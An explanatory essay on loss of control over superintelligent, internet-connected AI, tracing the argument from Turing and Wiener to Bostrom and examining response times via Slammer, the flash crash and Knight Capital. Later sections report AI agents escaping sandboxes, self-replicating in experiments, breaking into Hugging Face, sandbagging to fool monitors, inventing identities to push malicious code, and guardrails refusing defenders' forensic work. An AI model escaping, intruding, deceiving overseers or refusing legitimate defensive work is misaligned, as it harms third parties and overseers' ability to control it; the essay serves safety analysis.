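# Loss of control over a superintelligent system connected to the internet, and the case for safeguards built in before deployment

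## The argument and its origins

Loss of control over a superintelligent system is a hypothetical disaster in which an AI far more capable than any person acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The AI has access to the internet and does lasting harm before anyone can stop it.

In the simplest version of the scenario, a company connects a very capable system to the internet because it is much less useful offline. The system can then write and run programs, send messages, pay for services and log in to other machines. One night it starts doing something its makers never wanted. An engineer sees odd entries in a log an hour later, two colleagues spend another hour working out what they mean, and by the time somebody cuts the power, copies of the system are running on rented computers in other countries. *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a press release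 from the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, describes a more extreme version in which the AI replaces all existing programs and takes over every machine online.

Scenarios of this kind gave rise to the argument that developers must build basic protections into the hardware and algorithms of such a system before they release it. The scenario remains a forecast. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists recent experiments on AI systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown, and treats them as evidence about separate abilities, not as a sign that today's systems could escape control altogether.

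### Terms

Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) quotes this definition from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The breadth matters because a machine that outperforms people at only one task, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic, does not raise the same concern. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a slightly stricter definition, under which the AI must substantially surpass people in all capacities, including economic and military ones.

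Loss of control means that an AI acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it in time. Official definitions differ from this and from each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for cases where nobody controls the AI and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", a definition that Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The differences matter because the argument for built-in safeguards is about whether people can intervene in time. Suppose an AI agent wipes a hospital's records in ten seconds and then halts. This is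 a loss of control under the first definition if nobody could have stopped the agent in time, but it is probably just an accident under the Safety Report's definition, since nobody has to regain control of anything.

Deployment means making a system available for real use, as distinct from training and testing it. The distinction is less clear if the system has a network connection during testing, because it can already reach the outside world. A safeguard added only at release may therefore come too late.

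A built-in protection is a safeguard that is part of the hardware or the algorithm from the start and works without a person reacting. For example, a household fuse melts when the current is too high, whether or not anyone is at home, while a smoke alarm needs someone to hear it.

### The five steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. A system with an internet connection can act quickly and in many places.
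2. People notice what it does, and respond, only after a delay.
3. Some of the harm it could do is permanent.
4. Protection that relies on human reaction may therefore come too late.
5. Protection must therefore be in place beforehand and must work without that reaction.

The delay, or response time, is how long people need to notice an action, understand it, decide what to do and act. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the Safety Report, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage.

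The argument depends heavily on some of the system's actions being irreversible. If people could reverse everything it did, a late response would cost money and little else. People can restore a deleted file from a backup, but they cannot make a published secret private again or delete a copy of the AI from a computer they do not know about.

The argument does not include intelligence among its premises, since a stupid program can also be fast, widespread and destructive. People usually make up for being slow by thinking ahead, as a driver who knows the road brakes before a bend. Superintelligence removes this advantage because the system plans further ahead than its operators. Such a system could also further delay their response by concealing what it does.

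The weakest step in the argument is from the claim that safeguards added after deployment may come too late to the claim that they must be built in beforehand. The mere possibility of harm isn't enough to create an obligation to prevent it, and people accept small chances of irreversible harm when they board a plane. The conclusion therefore needs the further premise that the harm is likely enough or large enough to justify the burden of preventing it. Much of the disagreement about the argument is about that premise.

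Even if all five steps are right, they don't show that anyone can build the protection people need, or settle where it should sit. Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, puts much of it in the AI's surroundings. Examples include hardware that won't run autonomous machines without cryptographic authorisation, and physical shutdown controls on energy infrastructure that stay in human hands. These are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that an AI can't get around, however clever it is. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the halts that stop trading when a stock market falls. These fit the argument's conclusion well, even though they leave the AI itself unchanged. For an AI that deliberately works against its controllers, however, Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of escalating measures that someone has to authorise.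 This reintroduces the human delay, and Gruetzemacher concedes that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions.

If no adequate protection exists, in the AI or around it, the same five steps become a reason not to build the system at all. MIRI comes close to this position. Its researchers expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction, and they propose an aggressive policy response, with no built-in safeguard as a fallback.

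### From Turing to Bostrom

The worry is almost as old as the computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme, the British mathematician Alan Turing expected that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and said that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) reprints the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In another broadcast, *Can digital computers think?* (1951), Turing said that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but that even then the species ought to feel greatly humbled. He did not address in these remarks whether anyone would recognise the strategic moment in time.

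*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in *Science*, discusses a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after ten to twenty hours of practice. Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He argued that a machine can surpass people at a task without surpassing human intelligence, and that people may understand what it did only long after it has finished. Their criticism may then come too late to matter, just as a driver may hit a wall before reacting to the sight of it.

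Wiener saw that speed was only part of the problem, because people also need information to control a machine. Patients with ataxia have sound muscles but fall over because they get no signals about the position of their limbs. Similarly, an operator with a working off-switch may not know when to use it. The sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop, might have drowned while looking up the right spell in his master's library. In Wiener's other example, a bottle factory set to maximum output can bankrupt its owner without running at lightning speed, because the owner learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier.

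Wiener concluded in 1960 that where a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene, they had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. This is nearly the whole five-step argument. It leaves out the network, since Wiener's machines mostly do damage only where they are located, and it relies for protection on a correct purpose, which is much harder to inspect than a fuse.

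I. J. Good, a British statistician, had reached a similar remedy by different reasoning. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good's better-known 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, describes a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

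Gizmodo has pointed out that people who quote this passage tend to leave off the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. They also tend to omit the opening sentence of Good's paper, which makes human survival depend on building such a machine early. The condition is awkward because the machine must already be docile before people can learn from it how to control it, so they have to make it docile without its advice. Wiener had doubted that complete subservience and complete intelligence could go together, noting that many clever Greek slaves must have ended up directing less intelligent Roman masters.

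By the 1990s there were concrete proposals for keeping such a machine safe, by confining it or by giving it rules. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge rejected both. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge supposed that over some years of thought the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a weaker machine, and that competition would favour whoever left them out. This argument about competition applies to any safeguard that reduces performance, even on a machine without superhuman cunning.

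Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the vocabulary still used to discuss the subject. People have one advantage over a mind stronger than their own, which is that they "get to make the first move". The methods for using this advantage fall into two classes, which Alfonseca and colleagues set out in a table.

Capability control limits what the AI can do. Its makers can restrict its contact with the world, stunt it with poor hardware or data, make it depend on a reward that people control, or install tripwires that shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. Motivation selection shapes the AI's goals. Its makers can program in ethical rules, train the AI to stay within certain limits, give it a procedure for finding better moral rules than their own, or start from a mind that is already benign, such as a human brain, and extend it.

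Bostrom argues that either kind has to be in place before the AI becomes superintelligent. Afterwards, according to a summary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the AI could have a decisive strategic advantage over people. This is a stronger claim than Wiener's, which is that operators act too late because they are slow. An AI with such an advantage could defeat the correction however much time its operators had.

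Some safeguards on Bostrom's list, such as rewards that people hand out, would not count as built-in protection because somebody has to judge the AI's conduct first. A tripwire would count because it works without anyone watching. Both classes of safeguard have known drawbacks. The Max Planck Society notes that walling an AI off from the internet makes it much less useful. A badly chosen goal can be worse than none. For example, an AI told to maximise happiness might destroy all life and run fast simulations of happy thoughts.

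### Acceptance and doubt

The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell accepts the argument in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He distrusts the off-switch because a superintelligent machine with almost any objective would fail at that objective if someone switched it off, so it would foresee this and take steps to prevent it, even without a fear of death. Russell therefore wants the protection built into the algorithm, and would replace the standard design, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective.

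Alfonseca and colleagues accept the danger but doubt that safeguards built in before deployment can prevent it, arguing that no single program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will harm people. Vinge also accepts the danger but objects to confinement and rules as remedies.

Others doubt that superintelligence is coming, or that the word means anything. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but that this has not helped them much. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that the time to start preparing depends on how long the preparations take, as it would with an asteroid due in 2069. In his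 lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), the British AI researcher Yorick Wilks complains that Bostrom never explains where a superintelligence would get values hostile to people, or why it would keep its goals fixed. These are fair questions to put to Bostrom, but they matter less to the five steps, which do not require the system to be hostile.

The assumption that control would be lost quickly can also be challenged. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts a gradual loss as AI models gain influence over social and economic decisions. That would give people more chances to react, but only if they noticed, and the bottle factory example shows how a slow process can also escape its owner's control. The 2026 incidents involving AI agents on the internet may provide evidence about the speed of such a loss.

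Bostrom wrote that outside events would seem to happen in slow motion to a very fast mind. Wilks objects that thinking faster would not make such a mind act faster, just as someone who could compute statistics from a telephone directory at superhuman speed would still turn the pages at the ordinary rate. This seems right for a machine shut in a room. But much of what a machine can act on through an internet connection is software that also runs at machine speed, so the ordinary rate applies only to whatever still needs factories, deliveries or people.

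## How a connected system could act faster than people can respond

People keep control of a connected system only if their response time is shorter than the time they have before the damage is permanent. Written out, the condition is

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

with every clock starting at the system's first harmful step.

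The time to notice ends when somebody realizes something is wrong. This may take seconds if a service crashes, but it has no upper limit if the system hides what it does. The time to understand ends when people know enough about the cause to choose a remedy. The time to decide ends when someone with the authority accepts the consequences of stopping, which can be serious, since switching off a hospital's computers over a false alarm also harms patients. The time to act ends when the remedy has worked everywhere it needs to. How long people have before the harm becomes irreversible depends mostly on the kind of harm. A secret can't be taken back once it is published, while a bank may be able to reverse a fraudulent payment for hours or days.

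The four times add up because each stage normally starts only after the previous one ends. People can skip a stage, for instance by shutting the system down before they understand the problem, but they then have to accept many false alarms. A built-in safeguard removes the first three times because its designers made the decision in advance, but it can do this only for the kinds of problems they anticipated.

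### The Slammer worm

Some harm grows by copying, and the time on the right can then be very short. If each copy keeps producing new ones at a steady rate, the number of copies after time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

where N0 is the number at the start and d is the doubling time. The time needed to reach N copies is therefore t = d × log2(N/N0). Because of the logarithm, the number of targets hardly matters. Infecting a thousand times as many machines takes only ten more doublings, so nearly everything depends on d.

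Slammer, also called Sapphire, was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer without anyone's help. It appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003 and infected computers through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take one second, during the first minute. The team recorded 74,856 infected addresses in half an hour and believed the true number was at least that high. At the first-minute rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 after about 16.2 doublings, or 138 seconds.

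A rough calculation gives a similar doubling time. Each copy sent itself to about 4,000 random internet addresses a second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, a copy found a victim about every 14 seconds, so the number of copies doubled about every 10 seconds. If more machines were vulnerable, as the team suspected, the doubling time would be closer to 8.5 seconds.

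The doubling formula stops working as targets run out, because copies increasingly hit machines that already have the worm. Growth then follows an S-shaped logistic curve, on which Slammer would have reached 90% of its targets after about 165 seconds. But Slammer also slowed its own spread by flooding the networks it travelled on. The slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* show clean doubling for only about the first forty seconds. Scanning peaked after about three minutes, at more than 55 million addresses a second, and within ten minutes over 90% of the vulnerable machines had the worm.

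People responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was unusually easy to recognise. But *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the earliest blocking began long after the worm had reached almost every machine it could, and did nothing to limit the spread. Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes. At that rate it would have needed about 11 hours to reach its 359,000 machines, so a one-hour response could have helped a good deal once there were enough infections for anyone to notice.

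Slammer led to cancelled flights and cash-machine failures, and it disrupted the emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington. The worm spread faster than anyone could respond, but it was easy to remove and most of its effects were reversible. An interviewee told IT World Canada that people only had to restart the server, then patch it or close the port. Microsoft had released the patch about six months earlier, but servers where nobody had installed it were still vulnerable.

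### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Stock markets have also had accidents at machine speed. At 2:32 pm New York time on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price, so it sold faster when trading got busier. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, found that the contract fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and concluded that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, had made the fall worse but had not caused it. According to CME Group, which ran the exchange, the price dropped by 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second near the end of the fall.

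At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The pause was a circuit breaker of the kind Gruetzemacher recommends for AI accidents. The exchange had installed it in its own systems beforehand, and it worked without changes to the selling program or anyone else's software.

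The safeguard protected only one market, though. Other shares and funds kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 pm more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. A safeguard outside a system covers only the places where someone has installed it, and a system connected to the internet can reach a very large number of places.

Regulators responded by adding more circuit breakers. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a rule in June that year under which all American exchanges stop trading a share for five minutes if its price has moved 10% in the previous five minutes. Price limits on futures already existed, and date back to the market falls of October 1987, according to the law firm Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). Choosing the length of a pause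 is difficult. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* describes an advisory committee that thought a five-second pause had worked well on the day of the crash but might be too short if major news were moving the market. A pause stops the harm from growing while people catch up, but it doesn't repair the damage already done.

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital was sending orders to market through a system with no built-in pause. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of its eight servers, which left a disused function active there. That function could no longer detect when an order had been filled. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

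Most of the delay at Knight came from trying to understand the fault, rather than from failing to notice it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not set these up as alarms and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw an unusual position building up as soon as the market opened. The account held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position came from, and the system went on trading while they looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then began making the same mistake.

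Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped the orders before anyone knew what was wrong. The firm had a tool that displayed its positions, but a person had to watch it and remember the limits, which the screen didn't show.

### What a connection adds

A trading program can do harm only by trading, whereas a capable AI with an internet connection could break into other computers, spend money, rent computing power, copy itself and talk to people.

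The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks they can complete on their own. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than the trend. In December 2025, AISI found that models still struggled with attacks that require success at several stages in a row. By spring 2026, two models had completed one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.

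Money and rented computers would let a system expand without breaking into anything. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results on 11 simplified versions of tasks a model would have to complete to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying time on a cloud provider's machines. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at getting money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

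AISI nevertheless judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. Each added step lowers the chance of completing the whole sequence. For example, a model with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

### Copies that survive a shutdown

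*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent setting up a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy needs the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and the software that runs them.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence from start to finish. They gave each AI a single instruction to break into a deliberately weak server and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the attempts it did not refuse. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16%, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time.

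The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen, an open model that anyone can download. The Qwen models copied their own. One of them, small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in a third of the attempts it did not refuse. In a separate run, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next server. The spread took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

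Each copy takes about 54 minutes, far slower than Slammer. The worm was 376 bytes long and fit in a single packet, while the weights of the larger Qwen model in the test took up about 119 gigabytes, some 300 million times as much. If every copy kept making new ones and never failed, their number would double every 54 minutes. If only a share p of attempts succeeds, each round multiplies the number of copies by 1 + p, so the doubling time rises to 54 / log2(1 + p) minutes. That is about 63 minutes at a success rate of 81% and 131 minutes at 33%. At those rates, one copy would become a thousand in between 10 and 22 hours.

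These figures are illustrative, and growth on the real internet would probably be slower. The test servers had a single easy flaw and no defences, and the AI had their locations. Air and colleagues expect that the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers with suitable chips and exploitable flaws. They cite a figure of ten days for the time companies typically take to detect an intrusion. A doubling time of a few hours would still be fast by comparison.

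The first copy matters more for keeping control than the thousandth, because once it exists, the off-switch stops only the original. The right side of the inequality may therefore be the time to the first successful copy, which was usually under an hour in these tests.

A model that can copy itself may not try to do so unprompted. The Palisade researchers told their models to replicate, and AISI reports no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they examined had conflicting results. Their review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the steep improvement that Palisade measured. They add that researchers may never get fully realistic evidence on the most dangerous abilities,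 since nobody can responsibly release a self-copying AI onto the internet as a test.

### Contact with people

A connected system can also get people to do things for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included laypeople, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, some of whom competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI was reliably more persuasive, and roughly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

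Much of this advantage came from speed. In *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, an account of the work published by the Berlin science foundation Falling Walls, Hackenburg explains that the AI put more factual information into the conversation, and did so faster than any person could. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, the advantage disappeared.

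AISI found that some methods that make models more persuasive, such as prompting them to fill a conversation with claims that sound checkable, also tend to make them less accurate. A person who receives claims faster than they can check them is in the same position as Knight's staff.

This does not prove that an AI could talk a trained operator into breaking a security rule. Giving to charity is a much smaller step, and nobody had warned the donors to be on their guard. Uuk and colleagues rated the earlier evidence on persuasion only "weakly plausible", meaning that it offers some support but has serious limitations. But a system on the internet can approach thousands of strangers at once instead of relying on one operator, and it needs only a few of them to rent it a server or receive a parcel.

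### What isolation removes and what it costs

Isolation removes most of these routes. A system with no network connection can't log in to other machines, pay for anything or send its weights elsewhere, so switching it off leaves nothing running elsewhere. Isolation also gives people more time to respond, because each harmful step has to wait for a person to carry it out.

The remaining route is through the people who read the output. They may install a program the system wrote, build something from its design or simply follow its advice, as Vinge's imprisoned mind intended its masters to do. Reviewing the output first helps only if the reviewers can keep up. One person can check a page of code with some care, but someone who has to approve ten thousand lines a day is mostly trusting the system. The results on persuasion suggest limiting how much the system may write and how quickly, which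 removed the models' advantage in those experiments. These limits might not work on a superintelligence, which could produce better arguments as well as more of them.

How much usefulness a system loses by being offline depends on its job. A system that works on mathematics can do a great deal with a library stored on its own disks. One that handles customers' orders or watches a company's network for intruders can do almost nothing. Scientific work falls in between, because people can carry data in and requests for experiments out, but each exchange then moves only as fast as those people do.

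Developers are mostly moving away from isolation. AISI examined more than 1,000 public tools, published between December 2024 and July 2025, that connect AI systems to financial services. Newer tools increasingly let the AI carry out transactions, such as moving assets, rather than only read and analyse information. Vinge expected competition to favour whoever left the safeguards out, and this looks like an early case. Keeping one company's AI offline also has no effect on other companies' systems, so it achieves little if a competitor connects an equally capable one.

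### Whether speed is the right worry

A superintelligence might have no other computers to run on. The most capable models need far more specialised hardware than the small ones that copied themselves in Palisade's tests. Air and colleagues say that few servers on the internet have suitable chips even for the small models. In the logistic model, growth levels off early when targets are scarce.

This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would spread as Slammer did, but it gives only limited reassurance. Small models are improving quickly, and the chip that ran the self-copying one rents for $1 to $2 an hour. More importantly, an AI could act without leaving its own data centre, by sending out a program as small as Slammer that would run on ordinary machines.

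The need for physical action is a firmer limit on speed. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, discusses the objection that scientific progress depends on more than intelligence. Much of what scientists know comes from observation, sometimes over long periods, which thinking cannot replace. Nielsen believes that a superintelligence would remove many of today's bottlenecks but then run into new ones. A catastrophe that requires a new technology would therefore leave people more time to respond. But software already runs banks and emergency services, and Knight lost its $460 million without any physical action.

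Defenders can use AI too, and AISI points out that the skills that let a model attack a network also help people protect one. Copying a large model also leaves traces, including big file transfers and unusual activity on the receiving chips, although companies that work with AI produce much the same traces every day. A defending program that could cut a connection by itself might reduce the response time from hours to seconds, but most of the delay would return if it had to wait for a person's approval. After Slammer, Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against fast worms had to be automatic for this reason. Somebody has to install an automatic defence beforehand, so it supports the argument's claim about timing even though it sits outside the AI.

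A capable system might also go slowly to avoid detection. People noticed the Slammer worm because it kept scanning when there was little left to infect. Moore and colleagues noted that if it had stopped after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. The worm could have stayed dormant on more than 75,000 computers and done harm later.

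AISI has some evidence on whether current models could conceal themselves like this. It found that models can deliberately underperform on tests when instructed to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitoring. It also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for models doing this unprompted and found no cases, though it acknowledges that its monitor may have missed some.

If a system acted slowly, people would have plenty of time to decide and act once they noticed what was happening. But noticing could take longer than deciding and acting combined, so they could still respond too late. Circuit breakers would be little help, because they respond to sudden changes. A breaker that halts trading when a share falls 10% in five minutes would not be triggered by the same fall spread over a month. To stop a slow system, a safeguard would have to recognise what the system was doing,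 which is much harder to build than a limit on how fast it can act.

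## What happened when AI agents acted on the internet in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at two organisations did things on the internet that nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report* give dated accounts, which provide some real durations for the left side of the response-time inequality. At OpenAI, 54 days passed between the agents' first unintended internet access and the alert that led staff to discover what the agents were doing. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its alert, but by then the agents had been active for about three days.

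### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score on a task. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). OpenAI had not allowed internet access for many of the tasks, but the network restrictions failed.

The most serious activity came later, during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. Agents stuck on its tasks searched for the answers on other people's computers, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

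| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first access |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training first gain unintended internet access, and around this time an OpenAI team sees instances of it | 0 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 32 |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI opens a security incident | 40 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | 42 |
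| 8 July | Agents regain internet access | 43 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | 46 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off | 48 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 51 |
| 19 July | A further alert starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity | 54 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach | 55 |

OpenAI's own account, published in August, dated the first signs of the escape more than seven weeks earlier than previously reported. Early reports had described the 54 days as a failure to notice. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape on the weekend of 18 and 19 July.

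Staff had noticed warning signs three times before. In late May a team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced an alert to the ExploitGym test and let the test continue. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service, took it offline and closed the routes they knew about. But the people leading that response did not grasp the significance of what the agents had done, although colleagues had seen part of it weeks earlier. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

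So the time to understand accounts for most of the 54 days. Knight Capital had the same problem with its 97 unread emails. The company had the information, but it hadn't reached anyone who could see what it meant and had the authority to act on it.

The length of the delay also depends on which step counts as the first harmful one, since reaching the internet may not have harmed anybody in itself. OpenAI's alert came 8 days after the break-in at Hugging Face and 67 days after the first use of an outsider's credentials. That first use was on 13 May, when, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent searched Hugging Face with somebody's exposed access token during a training run that was allowed to use the internet. Even the shortest delay was too long, because the intrusion had ended six days before the alert.

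### How Hugging Face found the intruder

Hugging Face detected its breach more quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", after the intruder had spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. Hugging Face must therefore have detected the breach by early Monday afternoon, about two days after it began.

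Some of that delay was avoidable too. Hugging Face's monitoring had picked up signals of the attack, but according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), it rated them too low to call anyone on duty. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The agents weren't especially fast, and their attack succeeded mainly through persistence. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a replay of the attack, covers 17,613 logged actions over about four and a half days, or fewer than three a minute. On the busiest day, 11 July, noze counts 7,677, or one every 11 seconds. A few people could match that pace, though they would struggle to keep it up day and night while most of their attempts failed. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one machine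 to having administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's network. The defenders took two days to respond, which gave the agents enough time even at this pace.

Hugging Face's staff used AI to go through the log and work out what had happened, which they say took hours instead of the usual days. Forlini reports that they first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused most of the job because their safety guardrails could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, which they ran on their own machines. This complicates the case for built-in safeguards, because a safeguard that works without a person's judgement can also block the people trying to respond to an attack, and in this case it lengthened the response.

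Hugging Face cut the agents off before it knew whose they were. It could do so because it had to close the same security holes whoever the intruder was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The agents, however, were still running inside OpenAI's network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July, the day of the alert. The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

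Even within a single company, stopping the models took ten days, longer than ending the test. OpenAI began to halt the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and reported that all work with the main model's family had been shut down by 23 July. On 29 July, it shut down another version that it had overlooked.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be slightly generous, because OpenAI had already used the findings of its investigation to improve its monitors when it made the estimate. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted effectively on the alert on 27 June.

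A new rule on severe alerts may therefore matter more than the monitoring. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Staff could previously let a test continue when they did not fully understand what they were seeing. The rule makes that uncertainty a reason to stop the test, so staff no longer have to understand a problem before acting on it. More tests will be paused for false alarms, but a research test can tolerate that.

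A half-hour delay would have been short enough at Hugging Face but far too long against the Slammer worm. OpenAI says it ultimately wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown, which would be a fully built-in safeguard.

### The AISI tests

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so no network restriction failed there. It wanted to know what the models could do with the resources a capable human attacker would have. For the same reason, it had switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse.

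AISI had agents running on seven models attempt a security challenge on a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. These results don't establish a stable rate, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and some later agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

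In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code is public and open to contributions. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. The persuasion experiments left open whether an AI can talk a person with some training into breaking a security rule, and this refusal is a small piece of evidence on that question. However, AISI admits that several cases were close calls and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, prevented worse outcomes.

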